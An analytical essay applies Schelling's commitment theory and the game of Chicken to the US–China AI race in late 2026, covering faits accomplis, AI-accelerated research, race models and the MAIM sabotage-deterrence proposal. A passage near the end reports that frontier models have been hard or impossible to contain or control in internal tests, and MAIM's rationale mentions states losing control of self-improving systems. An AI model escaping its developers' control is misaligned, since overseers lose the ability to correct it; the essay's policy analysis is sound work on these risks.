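# Whether Commitment Tactics Favor the Leading or the Trailing AI Power

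## Chicken, commitment and the present gap between the United States and China

A commitment tactic is a move in which one side of a contest restricts its own later choices to make the other side give way. Economists and strategists developed the theory during the Cold War, usually using nuclear threats and wage disputes as examples. It also applies to the competition between the United States and China over advanced AI. The United States leads because its companies build the most capable systems, and China, the next strongest state, is the trailing power. Each would like the other to slow down, accept limits or live with a result it dislikes. Each also has some ways to commit itself, but these differ, so it is an open question which side such tactics favor.

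A side presses when it sticks to the course its rival objects to and yields when it gives that course up, and the two sides collide if both press. The leader presses by continuing toward the most capable AI it can build, perhaps as far as superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The trailing power presses by resisting that advance, either through sabotage or by running a higher risk of war.

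### The game of Chicken

The standard model of such a contest is Chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers steer straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Each cell in the table below gives the first side's payoff and then the second's, with higher numbers being better. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters more than their size.

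| | Second side yields | Second side presses |
|---|---|---|
| First side yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First side presses | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the second side expects the first to yield, it should press and get 4 instead of 3. If it expects the first to press, it should yield and get 2 instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to the first side. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one for each possible winner, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs.

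Each side's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the chance that the opponent presses. With these payoffs, yielding is worth 3 − *p* on average and pressing is worth 4 − 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third, so a side does better by pressing if it thinks *p* is lower than that.

Commitment works by changing that expectation. Suppose the first side visibly makes it impossible for itself to yield, which removes the upper row of the table. The second side can then yield and get 2 or press and get 0, so it yields, and the first side gets 4. If the second side had committed first, it would have won by the same reasoning. The commitment doesn't have to be certain, since the second side will yield once it thinks the chance that the first will press is above one in three.

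In the next version of the game, yielding to an opponent that presses is worth −1 to the second side instead of 2, and everything else stays the same.

| | Second side yields | Second side presses |
|---|---|---|
| First side yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First side presses | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first side makes the same visible commitment as before. The second side would now get −1 by yielding and 0 by pressing, so it presses, and both end up with 0. Pressing is now better for the second side whatever the first side does, since it still gets 4 rather than 3 if the first side yields. The first side could have yielded and taken 2, but it gave up that option by committing.

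So a commitment to press works only on an opponent that prefers yielding to collision. Whether the tactic helps the leader or the trailing power depends on this condition more than on any other. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made a closely related point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He wrote that committing first does not settle the outcome the way finishing first settles a foot race, because the outcome still depends on the second player. The first player does not control the second and can only change what the second expects.

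The payoff from yielding depends on what the yielding side would lose. Losing some markets and prestige may well be bearable, which corresponds to the 2 in the first table. Yielding could be much worse if it gave the rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Analysts disagree about which game the AI race most resembles, and the players themselves may not know. Schelling warned against inferring an opponent's values by introspection. In his example, the father of a kidnapped boy will not learn much about the kidnapper's lowest price by asking what his own would be. A leader that misjudges its rival's values in this way could commit itself, confident that the rival will yield, and cause a collision.

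### What a commitment needs

Much of the theory goes back to *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which later became a chapter of the same book. It describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows this. The buyer can announce that he will not go above $16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe him. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. He now has a real reason to refuse any price above $16,000, so the seller can accept that price or lose the sale.

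For this to work, the seller has to know about the bet. A secret bet only limits the buyer's flexibility. The bet also has to be hard to undo, but Schelling noted that the seller in his example could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A pledge is therefore weaker than it looks if the opponent can reach and pay off the person to whom it was made. Finally, the buyer has to commit first. If the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet just prevents a sale.

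Committing first is harder when news travels slowly. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its author once signed but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives and be stuck with incompatible positions. Being out of reach can then help a side, provided the other side knows about it, because no message can discourage the unreachable side from committing.

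States have no recognized ceremony that binds them absolutely, so they rely on laws, public opinion, reputation and placing troops where retreat would be very difficult. American negotiators, for instance, hold a firmer position when a statute limits what they can offer and Congress will not meet in time to change it. Schelling cautioned that neither party can usually tell quite how strong a commitment is, and that a side may bind itself to demanding more than the other can concede, which leads to the breakdown in the second table. He also noted that the means of commitment are not equally available to all parties. Democratic and totalitarian governments, for example, may differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion. He concluded that who can commit, how, and with what assurance that the other side will understand are mainly empirical questions.

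### Threats, promises and assurances

A simple commitment fixes what a side will do, while a threat fixes how it will respond to what the other side does. Schelling used "threat" only for responses the threatener would rather not carry out when the time came, and preferred "warning" for those it would want to carry out anyway. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat and has to give the trespasser a reason to believe him.

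In one of Schelling's examples, the player who moves first can make a move that secures a payoff of 2, because the second player's best reply also suits the first player. But if the second player can commit to answering that move in a way that leaves both with nothing, the first player must choose between 1 and 0, and takes 1. If the threat is believed, it works even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim.

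In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling used the Soviet suppression of the 1956 Hungarian uprising as a real case. In his account, Western governments stayed out because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, that Hungary was not worth the risk. They did not have to believe that a war would hurt them more than the Soviet bloc. A trailing power that cannot win a war can use the same reasoning. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, is based on it.

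A promise is a commitment made to the opponent, so the opponent can release the side that made it. Two parties need promises whenever one of them will act later, outside the other's control, and could gain by cheating. Schelling gave the example of a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would swear not to inform on him but cannot make the oath binding, so both are worse off. Firms solve this problem through the courts. A company needs the "right" to be sued because nobody would lend to it otherwise.

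States rarely have a court to enforce their bargains. Schelling suggested that they could tie a bargain to something both can observe, even if it is not what they care about, or split it into small steps so that neither risks much at a time. For example, two donors might each promise a million dollars to charity if the other gives too, but each may fear being the only one to pay. If they alternate small contributions instead, either can stop as soon as the other does.

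An assurance is a promise, attached to a threat, to do no harm if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person a reason to stand still only if he believes standing still will keep him safe. Schelling explained in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt influences someone's choice only as long as the threatener can still withhold the harm. An opponent who expects an attack whether or not he complies has a reason to strike first.

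Assurances are easier to give in deterrence, where a state only demands that its rival stay where it is, than in what Schelling called compellence, where it demands that the rival do something. In deterrence, each quiet day is further evidence that both sides are keeping the bargain. But a state that orders its rival to move back a mile has to convince it that a demand for a second mile will not follow, and often the only evidence it can offer is its own past record.

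In Chicken, an assurance raises the value of yielding. If the leader could credibly promise not to exploit its advantage, the rival's payoff from yielding might rise from the −1 in the second table back to 2, and the leader's commitment to press might then succeed. Without that promise, a threat could leave the payoff at −1.

### Why weakness can be an advantage

None of these tactics requires superior strength, and some of them work better without it. Schelling wrote that in bargaining, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." A strong party with many options has trouble convincing anyone that it will not take an easier one when the moment comes, a problem that a party with no alternatives does not have.

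He explained the mechanism with a legal idea, the "last clear chance". Before an accident, there may be a period when only one party can still prevent it. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver sees this, the other driver has to give way. Officials do something similar when they spend their annual budget so early in the year that the need for more money becomes irresistible. The Greek commander Xenophon also used this tactic when he expected an attack, placing his men with their backs to an impassable ravine so that only the enemy could retreat.

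A reputation for recklessness can serve the same purpose. Schelling retold a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists walks past the London police unharmed. He carries explosives, with the trigger in his hand, and the police believe that he would use them. Schelling doubted that a government that has to appear responsible could keep up such a reputation for long. But he thought it equally hard for any government to guarantee moderation in every circumstance, so an opponent always has to consider the risk of an impulsive response.

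This logic favors the trailing power in some respects, because a state that believes it has no other way to protect itself is more convincing when it says it will fight than one that could comfortably wait. But a state that cannot seriously harm its rival gains nothing by having no way out, just as Conrad's chemist would gain nothing without his explosives. The stronger side can also try to act before the threat exists. Schelling considered this the best defense, because once the act is done, the other side no longer has a reason to threaten. Strategists call this a fait accompli, a change made before the other side can stop it, which leaves that side to accept it or escalate.

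### The gap in late 2026

The size of the lead depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In November 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top of the index.

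The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The comparison leaves out any models that companies in either country have not publicly released.

Other measures make the gap look very small. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. These figures are more consistent with the others than they seem. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag amounts to about eight points, which is less than 5% of the leading models'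 current scores in the 170s. The indexes measure different things, but a gap of a few percent can clearly represent half a year of progress. Months are the more useful unit for a study of commitment because they indicate how long one side would have a capability that the other lacks.

Reports from the last weeks of November suggest that the gap may widen. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described pressure from a new Commerce Department rule and from American AI companies' clampdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) had noted that distillation could undercut the American limits on chip sales, so each measure closes a way around the other.

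The effects may already be visible. According to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026), the restrictions, which also cover access to data centers outside China, are delaying GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.AI. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months but expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which would be above the recent average but well within the range since 2023.

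The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference between models. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it cost $6.4 billion and has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. In a separate analysis in November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that this is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would put Colossus 2 at well over a million H100s. Two sites can't represent their countries' total computing power, but figures for chip production also show an American lead.

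Huawei's main bottleneck now is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's advantage in total computing power would fall from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold over the same period.

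Private companies hold the American lead. Industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of the Stanford index, and Caixin Global put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Washington can restrict exports and pressure developers in other ways, but it does not own the models or direct most of the research.

Schelling wrote that bargaining through an agent can make a threat more credible. An insurance company, for example, can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. AI companies likewise have their own reasons to continue development, whatever their government prefers. That may make continued American progress more believable and an American promise to stop less believable.

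China, the trailing power, has nuclear weapons. This makes a collision worse for both sides, which is a reason to think that the first table is the right one. But it also gives China something very valuable to lose by yielding, its nuclear deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a fear among some analysts that advanced AI could neutralize a rival's deterrent by locating and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a leak-proof missile defense possible. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

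If Chinese leaders came to share the fear, they might decide they would rather confront the United States while their deterrent still works than accept an American superintelligence. The second table would then apply. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That is some evidence that Chinese leaders do not currently share the fear, though it could also mean that they doubt superintelligence is close.

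## How the leader commits: progress and deployment that cannot be undone

The leader's most direct way to commit itself is to advance. A government can go back on a promise to keep going, but once a system exists and many people rely on it, the rival's position has changed whatever the government later wants. A rival that cannot stop the system in time faces a fait accompli.

In AI, this could happen in stages. An American company trains a much more capable model without China's agreement, and perhaps without its knowledge. The company and its government then use the model in ways that are hard to reverse. Businesses reorganize around it, the armed forces build it into their plans, and its developers use it to build the next model. China can then accept the new situation or escalate. In terms of the game of Chicken, the leader has given up its option to yield through its actions, without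 having to announce anything.

This leaves the trailing power with the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. Schelling's example was the American landing in Lebanon in 1958, when the United States put ten or twelve thousand troops ashore during a developing crisis, before the Soviet Union had made any move. A significant Soviet intervention in Lebanon, Jordan or even Iraq would then have risked a direct clash with American forces. Schelling noted that retreating is harder than not landing in the first place, so the landing left the next step to the Soviets.

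He also retold a story about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who liked to say that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that this was true for him too, he reportedly answered that the West would have to cross a frontier. The leader in AI has a similar advantage, because its companies can train models at home, in Tennessee for example, while a foreign government would have to cross a border to sabotage the data center.

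### What states have gained by acting first

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes international crises as contests between a challenger that tries to make gains unilaterally and an adversary that tries to stop it. Scholars of international relations often describe them as tests of resolve, in which a state gets its way by making credible threats. Altman collected data on every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918 and found that states gained land this way far more often than by coercing its owner into giving it up.

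Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted what Altman calls gray areas, either islands awkwardly placed between two countries or ambiguous borders. A challenger is less likely to provoke a war there because the victim has no clear line to defend. Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to bookseller Sanctum Books' description, large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures have continued. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas today they more often take a small region and then try to avoid war.

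The tactic isn't limited to land. War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, cites Egypt's 1956 nationalization of the Suez Canal, which was decisive but involved neither gradual steps nor a threat.

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may be, and each new model is usually only somewhat better than the last, so a rival would struggle to name the release that would justify a confrontation. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman warned that a credible threat to retaliate for a full-scale attack does not necessarily deter a fait accompli. China's nuclear weapons may therefore deter an American attack and still do little to slow American AI research.

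The record is less encouraging for the leader in other ways. States presumably attempt land grabs where they expect little resistance, so their successes don't show that the tactic would work against a rival's vital interests. According to Altman's slides, a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli is probably the most likely path to an American war with either country. The historical pattern also supports small steps much more than large ones. A slightly better coding model is a small step, like seizing a disputed island, but a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage would be closer to a large conquest.

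Small steps can also add up, so a rival that expects more of them may resist one that would not be worth fighting over by itself. In an extension of their model, the economists Baliga and Sjostrom show that expanding now can raise the risk of conflict later. Their examples of expansion are Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea.

### What is irreversible, and for whom

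An advance can be irreversible for the leader, the trailing power or both. It commits the leader only if the leader cannot easily undo it, since otherwise the trailing power may hold out for a reversal. It works as a fait accompli only if the trailing power also cannot undo it without unacceptable losses.

Knowledge is probably the hardest thing to undo, because no government can make researchers forget that a training method works. But a country that knows how to build a system can still decide not to build or use it, so knowledge alone commits the leader to very little. Knowledge also spreads, and a rival learns where to look just from hearing that something is possible.

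Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is closer to burning the bridge behind an army, because anyone can copy the weights and nobody can recall every copy. But the trailing power can copy them too, so a leader that published its best model would make its deployment permanent and also give up much of its lead.

Economic dependence works differently because most companies use the leading American models through their developers' servers. If hospitals, banks and software firms come to rely on a model, the firms that would lose money from its withdrawal will lobby against it. But the developer can still switch off access, and the government can make it do so. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw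 its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The withdrawal is evidence against the idea that deployment automatically commits the United States. Washington stopped the use of two leading models on short notice, and China could reasonably conclude that Washington could do so again. Schelling wrote that deterrence usually fails because someone thinks he sees an option that the other side has not closed off. But the withdrawal was brief and only affected access. The models could return quickly because Anthropic still had them and knew how to build them. A longer interruption, after several more years of growing dependence, might be much harder to sustain.

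Military integration would probably bind the government more tightly. Armed forces that planned and trained around AI would need time to restore their older methods, and they would be weaker in the meantime. A government could also be bound this way without choosing to be. In the 1950s, the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where they would have been very hard to evacuate under attack. Schelling observed that this deepened a commitment the United States might have preferred not to have. AI companies could similarly bind a government by making its agencies dependent on their products.

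### AI that speeds up AI research

The leader's advance would be hardest to reverse if its models helped to build better models. The leader would then have a better product and also improve it faster, and a rival without such models would fall further behind each month.

There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

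The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica cautions that it may not apply to more complex work.

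Suppose the leader works at twice the old pace for a year while a rival that starts seven months behind continues at the old pace. At the end of the year, the rival has reached the level the leader had nine and a half months earlier, so its lag in time has grown by only two and a half months. But its lag in capability has grown from seven months of progress at the old pace to 19. If the leader worked at 1.4 times the old pace instead, the capability lag would be about 12 months of progress.

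This kind of advance is still not strictly irreversible, because it depends on large data centers, which a government can restrict and a rival may be able to damage. The calculation also assumes that the rival gets no similar help from AI, but the rival can get some by using American models or learning from them.

The main way to learn from a stronger model is distillation, which requires access only to its output, not its weights. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

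If the official is right, the leader faces a tradeoff. Offering a model to millions of customers creates economic dependence and makes the advance visible, but it also gives rivals outputs to train on. Keeping the model inside the company protects the lead better, but then nobody outside depends on the model, and the rival may not know it exists.

### Progress that the rival cannot see

Secret progress has the same weakness as a secret bet by Schelling's house buyer, because it does not change what the opponent expects. If American companies had a model that made further resistance pointless, but Chinese leaders did not know about it, those leaders would behave as they would if the model did not exist.

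Schelling discussed a case in which China made this choice. In late 1950, Chinese forces entered the Korean War secretly and suddenly, which gave them a great tactical advantage but no chance of deterring the United Nations forces advancing toward the Chinese border. He suggested that if China had entered early and conspicuously, the United Nations commander might have been content with what his forces had already won. Schelling thought surprise was probably a mistake, though he allowed that Chinese leaders may have wanted all of North Korea back, in which case no accommodation was possible.

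Secrecy helps a state prepare a fait accompli, since a rival can't stop a project it doesn't know about. But the state has to reveal the result afterward, or the rival will not adjust to it. A rival that discovers the project before it is finished may still be able to stop it, which gives the rival a reason to consider a preventive attack.

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can release these models safely, and that some want to keep future frontier models for internal use.

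These models are only partly hidden. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. A rival can tell from results like these that the leader has something much better than its public products, but it learns less about how well the same models would plan a military operation or find a submarine.

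Providing better evidence could reveal the leader's methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". At least when the details that would prove the lead would also help the rival catch up, the leader has to choose between convincing its rival and keeping its methods secret.

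Even people with inside access can disagree about how far a developer has progressed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have less information. It might underestimate the lead and resist too confidently, or assume the worst and act unnecessarily.

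Mills's reporting also casts doubt on whether the companies are bound to continue. Some employees want them to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably hope that the leader would slow down on its own, and that hope weakens the leader's commitment to press ahead.

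### Racing toward a shared disaster

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of an accident may have no effect on a race, however terrible the accident would be. If so, the leader's willingness to continue would be more credible than one might expect given the danger.

In Tan's model, two players with equal abilities race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Each player cares only about its average payoff. The game ends when one of them deploys AGI. Tan calls that player the Leader, but either player could deploy first, so the term does not refer to the country that is currently ahead.

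Deployment costs the first player *I*. With probability *π*, the system works as intended and produces a prize of value *V*. The second player gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. With probability 1 − *π*, the system causes a disaster that costs each player *D*, regardless of who deployed it. More time spent on safety research raises *π*, though with diminishing returns. The two payoffs are then:

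- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Being second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player wants to go first if the first payoff is larger. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 0.8, *V* is 20, *I* is 10 and the second player gets nothing. The threshold is 12.5, so both players want to go first. The table shows what happens when the disaster becomes ten times worse.

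| Cost of disaster to each player | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from being second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 6 |

The player who deploys expects to lose in either row, but expects to lose more by letting the other go first. Deployment would be profitable by itself only if *V* were above 37.5 in the first row or 262.5 in the second. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players deploy there despite an expected loss. The range widens as *D* grows. The paper subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order and gives a condition for the region's existence that does not follow from them, but neither algebraic slip affects the cancellation. If the second player gets nothing, the region exists whenever there is any risk of a costly disaster.

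More seriously, the comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example, that outcome would be worth zero to both players, which is better than −14 or −20. Tan defends the omission by saying that his model describes a race already underway, in which each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts it with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which models the choice before a race begins and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

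The result is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a player expects that if it waits, the rival will deploy with probability *q* and otherwise nobody will. With a disaster cost of 100, waiting is worth −20*q*, so deploying is better only if *q* is above 70%. With a cost of 1,000, *q* has to be above 97%. A worse disaster therefore encourages restraint unless each side is nearly certain that the other will deploy.

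A leader that commits to press is trying to create that certainty. In Chicken, this makes the other side yield, but in Tan's model it can make the other side hurry. Tan predicts that a lagging player who learns that its rival is close to deployment may deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defense. It can only do this if it has a system to deploy, so the danger is greater when the gap is small. A leader that can verify that its rival is still far behind is under less pressure and can spend the time on safety.

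Beliefs about safety can also make the race worse. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of working as intended and its rival's only 70%, the loss from disaster no longer cancels out of its decision. In the example, where disaster means a loss of 100, the threshold for deployment falls from 12.5 to zero. The player who most fears disaster may then be the most eager to deploy, as long as it trusts itself more than its rival. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of several leading American AI companies.

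### If the follower can retaliate or sabotage

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which the size of the disaster does restrain both sides. If each country can retaliate after being hit, waiting preserves the peace and has a payoff of roughly zero. The threshold for striking first becomes (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*, where *π* is now the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy. With the numbers used above, the threshold is 37.5 for a disaster of size 100 and 262.5 for one of size 1,000. If *π* falls to 10%, the threshold is 1,000 even for the smaller disaster.

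Tan assumes that the AGI race has no equivalent of this second strike because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. That is plausible for a superintelligence that can disable a nuclear arsenal, but a strong assumption for a weaker system. If China's submarines and mobile missiles survived an American deployment, China could still retaliate against the United States.

The effect of such punishment on the threshold depends on whom it hurts. Tan shows, in an analysis of legal liability, that a penalty falling only on the player who deploys does not cancel out, and the same is true of retaliation. If retaliation reduced the deploying side's payoff by 20 and left its rival's unchanged, the threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 37.5. But a war that hurt both sides equally would cancel out, as the disaster does, if each side expected its rival to deploy anyway and would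 itself fight when the rival deployed first. So a threat of mutual destruction restrains the leader only if the leader believes that holding back would prevent war.

Sabotage makes the prize less certain. If each side had a 50% chance of disabling the other's system before it could do any good or harm, the threshold would double to 25. The size of the disaster would still cancel out, because sabotage would reduce the probability of disaster equally in both payoffs. Sabotage can therefore make racing less attractive without making either side more responsive to the danger.

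### When the trailing power would rather fight

Whether the trailing power accepts a fait accompli depends on three quantities. Let *a* be what the trailing power loses by accepting the advance, *c* the expected loss from resisting, including the risk of war, and *p* the chance that resistance would undo the advance. Resisting is better if *p* × *a* is larger than *c*.

If *a* is 10, *p* is 50% and *c* is 20, the trailing power accepts, because resistance would save only 5 on average, which is less than *c*. If *a* rises to 100, resistance would save 50 on average, so the trailing power fights. The leader can still prevail by making its advance so hard to reverse that *p* falls to 10%, because resistance would then save only 10. The leader therefore wants to finish its advance before the trailing power can respond.

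The advances that would help the leader most also tend to have the largest *a*. Distillation makes this less severe, because a Chinese company that expects to match an American model within a year loses relatively little by accepting its release. Distillation therefore erodes the American lead but also makes it easier for China to tolerate. If the United States succeeds in blocking distillation, it will keep more of its advantage, but China will have more to gain from resisting.

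China has not treated its present lag as a reason for war, but an American system that threatened China's nuclear deterrent would greatly increase *a*.

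## How the trailing power commits: the threat of sabotage

A trailing power can warn the leader that it will damage any project that comes too close to a decisive strategic advantage, rather than waiting until the leader has finished an advance to decide whether to fight. If the leader believes the warning, it may conclude that the project is not worth starting.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known plan of this kind. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

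### What MAIM proposes

MAIM is both a forecast and a policy. The forecast, as Delaney summarizes it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that great powers will use cyberattacks or military strikes to stop a rival from becoming the only one with superintelligence, because they will fear for their security and even their survival. The policy is to make this response predictable enough that the threat alone restrains everyone.

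The trigger is an aggressive bid by one state for dominance in AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, gives the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A state that managed this might turn a lead of a few months into superintelligence before its rivals could catch up. It might also lose control of the systems it was building, which would threaten its allies as well as its rivals.

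A state would respond in steps, beginning with covert disruption, such as degrading the training of a model. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that starting with mild steps could give the rival chances to back down and let the saboteur learn whether those steps are enough before risking a severe one.

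Several measures are supposed to keep this process from ending in war. States would explain in advance how they would escalate, tie sabotage to concrete security interests and keep discussing the limits. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival saw the protection as an escalation. Later they would add verification, such as AI-assisted inspections of data centers. The original proposal also advised building large data centers far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

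MAIM relies mostly on denial, which means making the forbidden project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attacker even if the attack succeeds. This makes MAIM more credible, because a country that disables a dangerous project in time gets what it wanted, while a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating. In Schelling's terms, announcing the sabotage is therefore closer to a warning than a threat, because the trailing power would want to carry it out anyway.

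MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. For a trailing power, most of them depend on whether it can see the leader's progress, whether both sides recognize the same red line, whether sabotage would cause a lasting delay, and whether it would actually attack.

### Seeing the rival's progress

A foreign government would have to judge projects that even their developers don't fully understand. For example, developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and a model can improve considerably after its main training. The proposed remedy is for states to force each other to be transparent by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat depends on a line that would trigger sabotage, and nobody can monitor that line without the transparency.

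Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND warn that a state could attack prematurely because of bad intelligence about a rival's progress. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold adds that a sudden jump in capability could catch a state off guard.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these problems make conflict more likely, but attribute them to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM, since states would spy on and misread each other even without a deterrence regime. They also think spying is fairly easy now because most AI companies have lax security. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that circulated inside the Trump White House and reached a similar conclusion about the new American data centers.

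Their reply shows that MAIM did not cause the problem, but a deterrent still has to work under existing conditions. Access may not be enough either, since METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was very uncertain even with the company's cooperation.

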